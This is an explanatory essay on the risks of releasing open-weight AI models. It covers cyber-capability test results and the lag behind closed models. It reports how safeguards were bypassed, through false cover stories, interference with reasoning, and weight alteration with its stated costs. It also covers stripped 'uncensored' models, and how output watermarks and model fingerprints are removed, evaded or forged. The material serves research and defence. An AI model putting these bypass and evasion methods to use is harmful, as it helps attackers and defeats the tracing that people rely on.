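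OpenAI was assessing its own product and presumably wanted to release it, but it tested against a much stronger attacker than most developers do. It also compared gpt-oss with three competing open-weight models and gave extra training only to gpt-oss, so that comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download.

The comparison with o3 may have the opposite bias. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals, which the public can't get, to represent what an attacker could get from the hosted model through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. But a hosted service can also filter requests and ban accounts. If those controls work reasonably well, gpt-oss gave attackers more new help than the comparison suggests.

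### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models have improved greatly since that study. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates their lag behind closed models by finding the closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

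The shorter figure comes from 70 fairly narrow tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. The longer one comes from a simulated attack on a company's network, in which GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

CAISI also matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to Opus 4.6. In overall ability, it found GLM-5.2 similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

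In CAISI's tests, whether GLM-5.2 refused a request depended heavily on the wording. It refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used a jailbreak prompt. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that asked it to build working attacks without stating a malicious purpose, which agrees with SaferAI's results. Because an attacker can choose the wording, GLM-5.2's safety gap for building attacks was close to zero, and CAISI's cyber scores probably show roughly what a version without refusals could do. CAISI's biology results are less informative about such a version, because CAISI left the model's refusals in place and they blocked some requests.

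In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights became public. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The main test used the simulated company network on which AISI had tested GLM-5.2. The network has about 20 computers, and the attack has 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

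The average makes Kimi K3 look less dangerous than it may be, because in one of its ten attempts it completed the whole attack. If its true success rate is one in ten, the chance of at least one success in ten new attempts is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

One of the two best closed models completed the attack in six of its ten attempts, and the other in seven. Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate well, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Even if it is lower, an attacker who needs only one success can keep trying, at least where failed attempts go unnoticed.

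The lag in months doesn't measure the difference in ability. If closed models improve quickly, an open-weight model can stay four months behind while the difference in ability grows. AISI also cautioned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. In August, Z.ai published a model that came close to Mythos Preview.

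### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Fasano and colleagues concluded in their analysis for Anthropic that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, although defenders can also benefit from the model.

In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. A second test required taking full control of a program's execution. On 100 of its tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed every task. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that Kimi K3 also scored zero on this measure.

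Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws. One researcher ran it on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. It found several new flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, adds that the researchers found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned publicly known Chrome flaws into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

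As shipped, GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. Fasano and colleagues tested three ways to get past its safeguards, with 50 trials of each in a simulated setting. A false cover story worked 64% of the time, interfering with the model's reasoning worked 92% of the time, and altering the weights worked every time. The cover story failed against Claude, and the other two methods are impossible through Anthropic's hosted service.

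Altering the weights took about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need closer to 600 GPU-hours, or about $1,200. That is about a thousandth of the hypothetical attacker's smallest budget in OpenAI's study, though that attacker was also trying to make the model more capable. According to Vonk, the altered GLM-5.3 refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests and did no worse on science questions. Tom's Hardware reports refusal rates of 6% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for Flash.

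In practice, few attackers would have to pay even $1,200, because other people had published altered versions within days of the release.

GLM-5.3 looks further behind in CAISI's assessment than in Anthropic's. Vonk reports that CAISI gave it 61.1% on ExploitBench, where the best American result was 100%, and 9.4% on ExploitGym, where the best was 44.4%. Scoring explains part of the difference between the two assessments. CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete attacks. Anthropic's comparison also makes GLM-5.3 look closer to the frontier because it uses Mythos Preview, which was announced in April, rather than the best American score. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 lags by about four months, which is consistent with it coming close to Mythos Preview.

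Anthropic competes with Z.ai and doesn't publish its own models' weights, so it has a commercial interest in showing that open weights are dangerous. Vonk points out that Anthropic's analysis leaves out Z.ai's two-week delay. CAISI doesn't sell models, but it belongs to a government that has considered restricting Chinese ones. Z.ai benefits from high scores on cyber tests, which attract customers, and from a reputation for adequate safeguards.

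Evidence from outside Anthropic also supports the main findings. CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In Irregular's tests, the model completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

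### Why the true danger could be higher or lower

Because a release is permanent, a developer has to anticipate methods that don't exist yet when testing a model. OpenAI's study covered the methods its researchers had in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools basic, and that an attacker might get further by training gpt-oss on the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out. Many of gpt-oss's failures at hacking came from weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools. Developers have since become much better at training these skills, and someone could apply the newer methods to the old weights.

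Better tools can also improve a model's results without any change to its weights. Wallace and colleagues note that earlier researchers got better hacking results by having one program track the work and delegate parts of it to several copies of a model. AISI didn't try to tune its set-up to each open-weight model, so it thinks its results are probably slightly too low.

Test results also depend on how much time and how many attempts the model is allowed. In Z.ai's ExploitGym results, as reported by the journalists Baptista and Chen, extending the limit from two hours to six raised GLM-5.3's total from 105 tasks to 130 and Mythos 5's from 181 to 247, so the extra time helped the stronger model more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private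 copy of the software, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably alert its owners.

Some tests make a model look more dangerous than it is. The simulated company network has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the target that its designers built in. Success there shows that a model can attack a small, poorly defended company once it has a way in. It is much weaker evidence that the model could attack a bank with a security team. Biology tests have a similar problem, because good written answers don't show that a novice could use them to do the laboratory work.

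A model may also remember an answer instead of working it out. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that when Irregular tested GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws in open-source code, code recalled from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. That casts doubt on scores from tests that use old bugs. Memorisation doesn't explain the new browser flaws in Anthropic's tests, because nobody had published those flaws before.

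A developer should therefore leave a margin for improvements after release. It could start as TamperBench does, by trying many kinds of tampering and keeping the most harmful result, and then allow for later methods. For instance, if its own training and tools raised a model's score by ten points, it could assume that others will eventually add at least ten more. The size of this margin is a guess, but a developer that leaves none is assuming that nobody will ever do better than its own testers.

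### Marginal risk over several releases

OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by its small marginal risk. But Wallace et al. and Tse et al. both warned that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases.

As a rough example, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.3 scored 54%, all within about ten weeks. If every developer followed a rule that a new model may score at most ten points more than the best existing open-weight model, Kimi K3 would pass with an increase of eight points and GLM-5.3 would fail with an increase of 22. But if other companies had published open-weight models that scored 40% and 47% in the meantime, GLM-5.3 would have passed with an increase of seven. It would have been just as useful to an attacker, and open-weight models would still have gained 30 points since GLM-5.2.

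A developer can avoid this problem by also setting a fixed limit, in line with Wallace and colleagues' recommendation that releases consider absolute as well as marginal risk. The limit could be a level of ability that a model must not reach with its safeguards removed, whatever else is available. However, a fixed limit may lead a developer to hold back a model when an equally dangerous one is already public, which deprives users of the model and protects almost nobody. The marginal comparison is useful in that case, provided the developer removes the safeguards from the existing models too.

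Test scores also don't reflect price. AISI calculated that on tasks both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro cost $0.28. Comparing scores on those tasks would show no marginal risk, but $100 pays for eight tasks with Opus 4.5 and about 357 with V4-Pro.

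## Can outputs be marked so that others recognise their source?

A developer that can't see or stop what a downloaded model produces may still want other people to recognise its output. A teacher might want to know whether a model wrote an essay, and a social network might want to find many accounts posting text from the same model. Developers hope to make this possible by hiding a watermark in each text or picture for a detector to find.

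### Counting the favoured words

The standard method for text comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before each new token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The watermark changes the scores just before the pick:

1. The software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
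2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random, but anyone with the key can repeat it.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
4. It picks a token as usual, then makes a new split for the next one.

The bonus has the most effect when several words could fit. If two words are equally likely, one green and one red, a bonus of 2 raises the green word's chance from 50% to 88%. If only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the bonus changes almost nothing.

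The detector doesn't need the model. It uses the key to rebuild the lists, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (g − pT) / √(Tp(1 − p)).

T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of green ones, and p is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Someone who writes without the key will use about pT green tokens by chance. The top of the fraction is therefore the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom is the usual size of random variation in that number.

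Take a text of 200 tokens, of which 130 are green, with half the vocabulary on the green list. Chance alone would give about 100 green tokens, so the surplus is 30:

z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2.

About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score this high. The chance that a person wrote the text is a different figure, because it also depends on how common marked texts are. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging any text that scores above 4, which gives about three false alarms per 100,000 unmarked texts. A website that checked ten million human-written posts would wrongly flag about 300.

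In their test, 200-token passages from a small model had about 160 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. It mostly missed passages where the model had little choice of words, for instance when reciting memorised text. Computer code is hard to mark for the same reason. Short texts are hard too. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in the example above, a 50-token text scores only 2.1.

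Real false-alarm rates can be higher than the formula predicts. The formula treats each token as independent, but the same pair of words always gets the same colour, so a person who repeats a phrase can build up a surplus by accident. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each pair only once. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports a test in which the formula produced false alarms at a higher rate than theory predicted.

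Light editing doesn't remove the mark from a long text. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens, all green, and an editor who knows the key changes 200 of them. Each change can make both that token and the next one red, because the next token's list depends on the one before it. At least 600 tokens stay green, so z is still at least 6.3.

### Why the operator can leave the mark out

The software that runs the model adds the watermarking bonus, and the weights contain no trace of it. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them with ordinary software gets unmarked text and may never learn that a watermark existed. A hostile operator who has the watermarking software can skip the step that adds the bonus, just as they can skip a filter.

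Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that companies already use this kind of watermark in large hosted services. The method suits these services because the company picks every token on its own machines. For a downloaded model, the developer has to change the weights so that ordinary software produces marked text.

### Putting the mark into the weights

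One way is to train the model to imitate a watermark. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) used a model with the green-list bonus switched on as the teacher, and trained a second copy to match its probabilities without the bonus. This worked well for strong marks, although the signal was weaker than the teacher's. Subtler marks, which distort the text less, took much more training to learn.

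Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, avoid the training. They add small random numbers to the weights in one layer and keep the list of those numbers as the key. To test a text, the developer calculates how each of these weights would have to change to make the text more likely, and checks whether those changes line up with the key:

ψ = (ξ · d) / (σ × ‖d‖).

Here ξ is the list of added numbers, σ is their typical size, d is the list of changes and ‖d‖ is its length. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the text has nothing to do with the key, ψ varies like z and exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000. Block and colleagues prove that this holds whoever wrote the text, so repeated phrases don't cause extra false alarms. The added numbers hardly affected the model's abilities. On a school mathematics test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61% with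 the mark and 63% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024), Christ, Gunn and colleagues describe a third method, which gives each token in the vocabulary a small random bonus or penalty that stays the same whatever the context. The detector adds up these values for the distinct tokens in a text, and about 300 tokens are enough. They make the most ambitious claim, that the mark is "unremovable", and prove it under the assumptions that the attacker doesn't know the original model, can do no better than guess that it is somewhere near the marked one, and changes only these bonuses and penalties. In their experiments, the strongest attack reduced detection to 50% only after the text's quality score had fallen to 0 out of 100.

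The proof is sound, but its assumptions exclude an easier attack. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that no prominent open-weight model has a place for such bonuses in its last layer. The developer therefore has to add one, and an operator can simply disable it.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) puts the mark in a part of the last layer that every language model has. The altered layer favours different words in different contexts, which makes the pattern harder to work out, but it tends to favour the same words in passages with similar meanings. The developer publishes the altered layer and keeps the original secret. The detector measures how much more likely a text is under the marked model than under the original.

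This can't work for a model whose original weights are already public. The detector's usual score for unmarked text also depends on who or what wrote it, so the developer has to choose a threshold by testing the detector on human writing. A threshold that suits news articles may produce more false alarms on poems.

Many image generators first make a compressed version of a picture, which a decoder then turns into pixels. *The Stable Signature* (2023) fine-tunes the decoder so that every picture contains the same hidden string of bits. A separate network, trained partly on cropped and compressed pictures, reads the bits. The fine-tuning takes about a minute on one graphics chip and uses fewer than 500 images, according to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025). But Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Signature is Unstable*, removed the mark with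 further fine-tuning and kept the pictures' visual quality.

### How much of the signal survives

Gloaguen and colleagues put several kinds of mark into Llama 2 7B, modified the model in ways people commonly modify downloaded models, and generated 100 texts of 200 tokens each time. The table shows the share of marked texts the detector caught when set to a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Change to the model | Imitated green lists | Noise in one layer (GaussMark) | Fixed bonus per token (Christ and colleagues) |
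|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Removal of half the weights | 100% | 97% | Not tested |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 35% | 48% | 24% |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 22% | 29% | 23% |

The compression and removal rows each show one of several methods tested. Compression does little damage to the mark because it is meant to preserve the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning on web text teaches the model to write like unmarked text. A detection rate of 22% is poor when the detector also flags 5% of unmarked texts.

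At the earlier price of two cents a step for a model of this size, 500 steps cost $10. A careless operator may do the same thing by accident. The damage depends on the subject. After 2,500 steps on mathematics problems, the detector still caught 55% of news-style texts with imitated green lists, but the mark was much weaker on mathematics.

More training on marked text improves detection. When Gloaguen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small, old model, on about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million, detection after 2,500 steps of further training on web text rose from 73% to 84%. This is a modest gain for more than 200 times as much training, which would be very expensive with a large model.

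Newer methods do better, but changing the model still makes their marks harder to detect. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports 70% detection after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500, compared with 48% and 23% for the best earlier methods, all at a 5% false-alarm rate. *MarkTune* (2025) reports that, at a stricter 1% false-alarm rate, its detection rate fell from 96% to 75% after compression to 8 bits and to 58% after a merge, so even compression can weaken a mark.

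*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on merges because people have published more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. At every training step, its method temporarily mixes the model with its unmarked original and trains the mixture to show the mark, much as TAR trains refusals against simulated attacks. This raised detection by 25 percentage points on average for one popular merging method. But the models people merge have usually been fine-tuned first, and fine-tuning alone had cut detection from about 98% to between 15% and 25%, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

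Bakshi and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, which developers do to nearly every chat model. After it, OpenStamp's detector still caught every marked news passage, but only 70% of answers to users' requests. With imitated green lists, detection was 95% for news passages and 9% for answers. Testing only on news passages can therefore make a mark look much more durable than it would be in a chatbot.

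They also had another language model paraphrase the marked texts, again with a 1% false-alarm rate:

| Mark | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 91% | 79% |
| Fixed bonus per token | 72% | 72% |
| Imitated green lists | 60% | 60% |
| GaussMark | 55% | 41% |

OpenStamp's result holds for a single paraphrase by a program that isn't trying to defeat the detector. Someone trying to evade detection could paraphrase several times, or use one of the many open-weight models that have no mark. For now, marks in weights are useful mainly when people run a model more or less as released. That may still cover a lot of spam and homework, because people who don't care about the mark have no reason to remove it.

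### Signed metadata

A developer or operator can also attach a signed record to a file. The software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents. It adds details such as which program made the file and when, then signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes even one pixel, the file no longer matches the hash in the record.

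A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a watermark, because checking it doesn't involve statistics and nobody can forge it without the private key. It proves only who signed the file and that the contents haven't changed since, so a signed picture can still be misleading.

But the record is separate from the picture, so it is very easy to lose. Screenshots don't include it, and many programs drop it when they resize a picture or save it in another format. Plain text can't carry such a record once someone copies it into an email. A watermark in the picture or wording is more likely to survive all of these, so it makes sense to use both.

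Signed metadata has the same problem as the green-list bonus when someone else runs the model. Tse and colleagues note that the provider of a hosted model can attach these labels as it produces each output, while a local copy can run without adding them. The developer also can't safely include its private key in a public download, because anyone could then sign any file in its name. A cooperative operator could sign with its own key. In a locked deployment, the trusted execution environment could hold the developer's key and sign each output before it leaves the protected area.

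Signatures may be more useful for genuine material, because a newspaper or camera maker has a reason to sign its photographs and keep the signatures intact, while a person making fakes has a reason to avoid signatures.

### What a missing mark means

Marks can help platforms find related posts and help developers keep AI-written text out of their training data. Some governments also want them so that the public can tell what is synthetic. Marks don't prevent misuse, though. A scam message does its harm when the victim reads it, even if a detector later traces it to a model.

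The absence of a mark says very little. Suppose models wrote half the texts on a website, a fifth of those texts came from marked models, and the detector catches 90% of marked texts. It then finds 18% of the AI-written texts. Of the texts without a detected mark, the share written by AI is

(0.5 × 0.82) / (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5) ≈ 45%,

ignoring false alarms. Before the check it was 50%. A school that treated every unmarked essay as the student's own work would be wrong nearly as often as if it had never run the detector.

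### Who holds the key

If the developer publishes the key for a green-list watermark, any platform can check texts quickly and without the model. But anyone can then see which words are green, and can rewrite a text to remove the mark or add one to something a person wrote. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore also describe a private version, in which the developer keeps the key and people send it their texts to check. The developer then sees those texts, and everyone has to trust its answers. If it stops offering the service, nobody else can check for the mark.

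OpenStamp needs a private detector because its secret is the original layer. Detection also takes more computation, since the developer has to run each text through the model.

A platform would need detectors from many developers, and their false alarms add up. With 100 detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, independently of one another, the share of human texts that at least one of them flags is

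1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

At three false alarms per 100,000, the share would be only 0.3%. The 1% and 5% false-alarm rates in the tests above are fine for comparing methods but far too high for accusing anyone.

Even a private key doesn't prevent forgery, because another model can learn the pattern from marked texts. Gu and colleagues collected marked answers from a version of Llama 2 that refused every harmful question in their test. They trained another model on those answers, leaving out the refusals. The second model answered 71% of the harmful questions, and its harmful answers tended to carry the first model's mark. The typical forgery was fairly weak, with a score that unmarked text would reach about one time in 500. A detector with a threshold of 4 would have missed most of them, though more training might produce stronger forgeries. Gu and colleagues conclude that nobody should use a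 watermark to blame a particular model for a text.

Users hardly need to forge an open-weight model's mark. Gloaguen and colleagues observe that a user can get past the model's refusals and have it write harmful text with a genuine mark. Every downloaded copy has the same mark, so a detector can at best identify the model, not the person who ran it.

A developer that supplies a closed model to a few customers could give each customer's copy a different mark. If a marked document turned up in public, the developer would know whose copy had probably produced it. This works only if the customers don't cooperate, because two of them could compare their copies and see which weights differ.

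## What can a developer learn about copies and uses after release?

A developer that publishes weights can't see what people ask its model, but many copies and derivatives leave public traces.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Download counts | How popular a model is | Copies from other sources, and who runs the model or why |
| Public derivatives | How people change the model | Changes that nobody publishes |
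| Hosted services | How a service's model answers test questions | Customers' requests, and sometimes which model it is |
| Internet scans | Servers that accept requests from strangers | Computers behind a firewall or without a connection |
| Incident reports | Harm that someone noticed | Unnoticed harm, and often which model caused it |

None of these sources covers private offline use. Someone can download a model once, disconnect the computer and use the model for years, and the developer would see only one extra download.

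### Counting stripped models

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) searched Hugging Face for stripped models, which are derivatives modified to remove refusals. They found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary computers. People published about 89 new originals a month until an automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

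The count of over 6,000 that WXXI News reported covers only one method of removing refusals, but it probably includes copies as well as originals. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the tool's maker claimed to the Financial Times that people had used his product to make more than 3,500 models, and that others had downloaded these models 13 million times.

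Taken at face value, the 13 million downloads average about 3,700 per model. That shows strong interest but doesn't measure harm or the number of users. One person may try ten models, an automated system may fetch the same file every day, and a single downloaded copy may serve thousands of people. The count also doesn't show why people downloaded the models. If two million people made those downloads and one in 100 intended serious harm, there would be 20,000 dangerous users; at one in 10,000, there would be 200.

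Published software gives a better idea of what people use stripped models for. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend these models. They classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, for instance because they were meant for fraud or hacking. The other 75% could serve harmless or harmful purposes. A language model sorted the programs, and nobody measured its accuracy. The programs averaged about seven stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, so many may have hardly any users.

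Some hosted services also build on stripped models. One company commissioned a version of a Mistral model that very rarely refuses requests, and sells access to it. Mistral could test that service by sending it questions, but only the company can see what its customers ask.

### Servers left open to strangers

Ollama, a free program for running models, by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. An operator can open it to the internet by changing one setting, and it doesn't require a password. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once, while about 23,000 that were often online accounted for most of the sightings. At least 201 had standing instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number is probably higher, because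 the researchers could read only instructions that were publicly visible.

Other scans give very different totals. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reports that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026. A one-day scan will find far fewer servers than ten months of scanning, so this total doesn't mean the number has fallen sharply. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*, Censys found that exposed AI software grew by 63% in nine months, to 267,915 internet addresses. But 113,926 of those ran a tool for automating office tasks, not a model server.

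Scans mostly find careless operators, and they miss any hostile operator who keeps Ollama's default settings. Some of the careless operators are also victims. Rapid7 saw signs of strangers on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers it found, but it sent the models no prompts, so it doesn't know how many of those strangers used them. The security company Sysdig has described an attacker who ran a hacking tool on somebody else's open server, which cost the attacker nothing and left no account to trace.

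Even when a scan finds a model, the name listed on the server may be wrong. Rapid7 found 1,190 servers that listed closed models such as GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus. These were presumably small open-weight models that someone had renamed.

### Recognising a model by its answers

A developer can use a fingerprint, an unusual answer that its model gives to a particular prompt, to check whether a service is running that model. For example, the developer might train the model to answer the secret prompt "Which lake did the tailor paint?" with "Seventeen herons". If a service gives the same answer, it is probably running a copy or derivative of the model. The developer can also find fingerprints without training, by searching for prompts that the model already answers in an unusual way.

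One match could be luck, so the developer uses several prompts. Suppose an unrelated model would give each expected answer one time in 1,000, and three out of ten prompts produce a match. There are 120 ways to choose three prompts from ten, so the chance of this happening by accident is about

120 × 0.001³ ≈ 0.00000012,

or one in 8 million. The developer can therefore recognise a derivative that has forgotten most of its fingerprint.

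This kind of check has worked in practice. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente et al., 2025) cites Llama3-V, which was released in 2024 without credit to the model it came from. Outsiders noticed that the two models gave the same peculiar answers, and Llama3-V's makers eventually withdrew it.

Fingerprint developers usually test whether their fingerprints survive ordinary fine-tuning or merging. Nasery and colleagues instead tested ten designs against an operator who tries to hide a model's origin and knows how each design works, but doesn't know the secret prompts. The operator made every fingerprint prompt fail for eight of the designs, and 94% and 65% of the prompts fail for the other two. The models remained almost as useful to ordinary customers. Many of the secret prompts looked like gibberish, and the models gave many of the answers with suspiciously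 high confidence, so the operator could detect and block them.

The 65% result is better for the developer than it looks. If each prompt fails independently 65% of the time, the chance that at least one of five still works is

1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.88.

A developer would want more than one match before accusing anyone, but it can always ask more questions.

Newer designs try to fix these weaknesses. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads the fingerprint over many natural-looking questions, and no single question reveals it. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) gives the suspected model a limited choice of answers. This method is meant to recognise fine-tuned and compressed derivatives, which an earlier design missed because its fingerprints didn't carry over to modified copies.

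A developer that forgot to add a fingerprint can still compare ordinary answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) counts how often two models choose the same next token, then compares this with the agreement between the suspicious model and unrelated models of a similar kind. Suppose the suspicious model agrees with the developer's model on 60% of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest unrelated model on 50%. Then

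z = (0.60 − 0.50) / √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 1000) ≈ 4.5,

which is very unlikely to be chance. The choice of unrelated models matters. Two models that both specialise in French may agree often without sharing an ancestor.

### Comparing the weights

When the suspect model's weights are public, a developer can use stronger tests. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, whose weights start out random. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights but doesn't reorder the units, so unit 17 in a derivative still resembles unit 17 in the original. In an unrelated model, unit 17 would resemble the original's only by chance.

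Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this into a statistical test. They pair the units of one model with the most similar units of the other and check whether the partners are in the same positions:

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (h(h² − 1)).

Here h is the number of units, and d is the distance between the positions of two partners. If every unit pairs with its counterpart, r is 1. For unrelated models, r is usually close to 0. If two neighbours among five units swap places, r is 0.9. A score at least that high would occur by chance about 4% of the time, in five of the 120 possible orders. With thousands of units, it would almost never occur by chance.

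Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2 and identified all 69 related pairs. One derivative had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 originally, and the test still detected the relationship. By contrast, 2,500 steps of fine-tuning hid most of the output watermarks described earlier.

Someone can defeat this test by rearranging the model's units, which doesn't change its answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built another test, which matches corresponding units between the two models and then measures how similar they are. It withstood rearrangement and even the retraining of whole layers from scratch. It has no mathematical guarantee about false alarms, but it behaved as expected on 141 pairs of unrelated models. It also identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to make the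 smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

Neither test detects a model that was merely trained on another model's answers, because its weights started from a separate random initialization. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that uses the order in which a model was trained on its data and requires access only to the suspect model's output. The test needs either a great deal of that output or several newly trained models for comparison.

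Ancestry tests can also map whole families of models. Horwitz and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), reconstructed the relationships among more than 500 models from their weights alone. Hugging Face has over a million models, most of them poorly documented. Comparing every pair would take about 500 billion tests, but a developer with 20 published models would need only about 20 million to look for their descendants. Casper and colleagues add that merged models, which have several parents, remain a problem. They also found no mention of tools for tracing copies in the technical reports of the most-downloaded open-weight models of 2025.

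Knowing which model a copy descends from doesn't show whether someone has removed its refusals. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) looks for signs of such removal in a model's internal activity, which could help a hosting site screen uploads. The study covered 14 fairly small models. Two of them, supposedly altered with the same technique, showed different internal patterns, so a detector built around one might miss the other.

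### Finding whose copy leaked

In 2024 an anonymous user published Miqu, a model that Mistral had shared privately with early customers. Zhu and colleagues' test confirmed that Miqu was descended from Llama 2 70B. If every customer had received the same weights, no ancestry test could identify whose copy had leaked. A developer can trace a leak by putting a different fingerprint into each recipient's copy, then trying each fingerprint's secret prompt on the leaked model.

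With many recipients, the developer has to guard against false accusations. Suppose 500 organisations have copies, and each innocent recipient's fingerprint has a one in 1,000 chance of matching by accident. The chance of at least one false match is about

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%.

If each fingerprint contains enough prompts to reduce accidental matches to one in 100,000, the figure falls to 0.5%. A correct match identifies the copy but not who leaked it, because someone may have stolen it from an honest recipient. Recipients who compare their copies may also be able to find and remove the differences, as with watermarks.

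A unique fingerprint in each recipient's copy is probably more useful for deterring leaks than for remedying them. Approved recipients have a good reason to protect a file that can be traced to them, but once the weights are public, identifying the source doesn't let the developer withdraw them.

### Evidence of harm, and of good uses

The clearest evidence of widespread harm comes from image models. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that modified open-weight models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that works to find and remove such material, identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*).

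Videos increased even faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that open-source video models became much more widely available that year. It also says the totals depend on where IWF analysts look and what the public reports. Part of any increase may therefore come from better searching, but the IWF believes it sees only part of the material (Euronews, 2026). The totals don't separate the output of open-weight and closed models, so they can't show how much harm any particular release caused.

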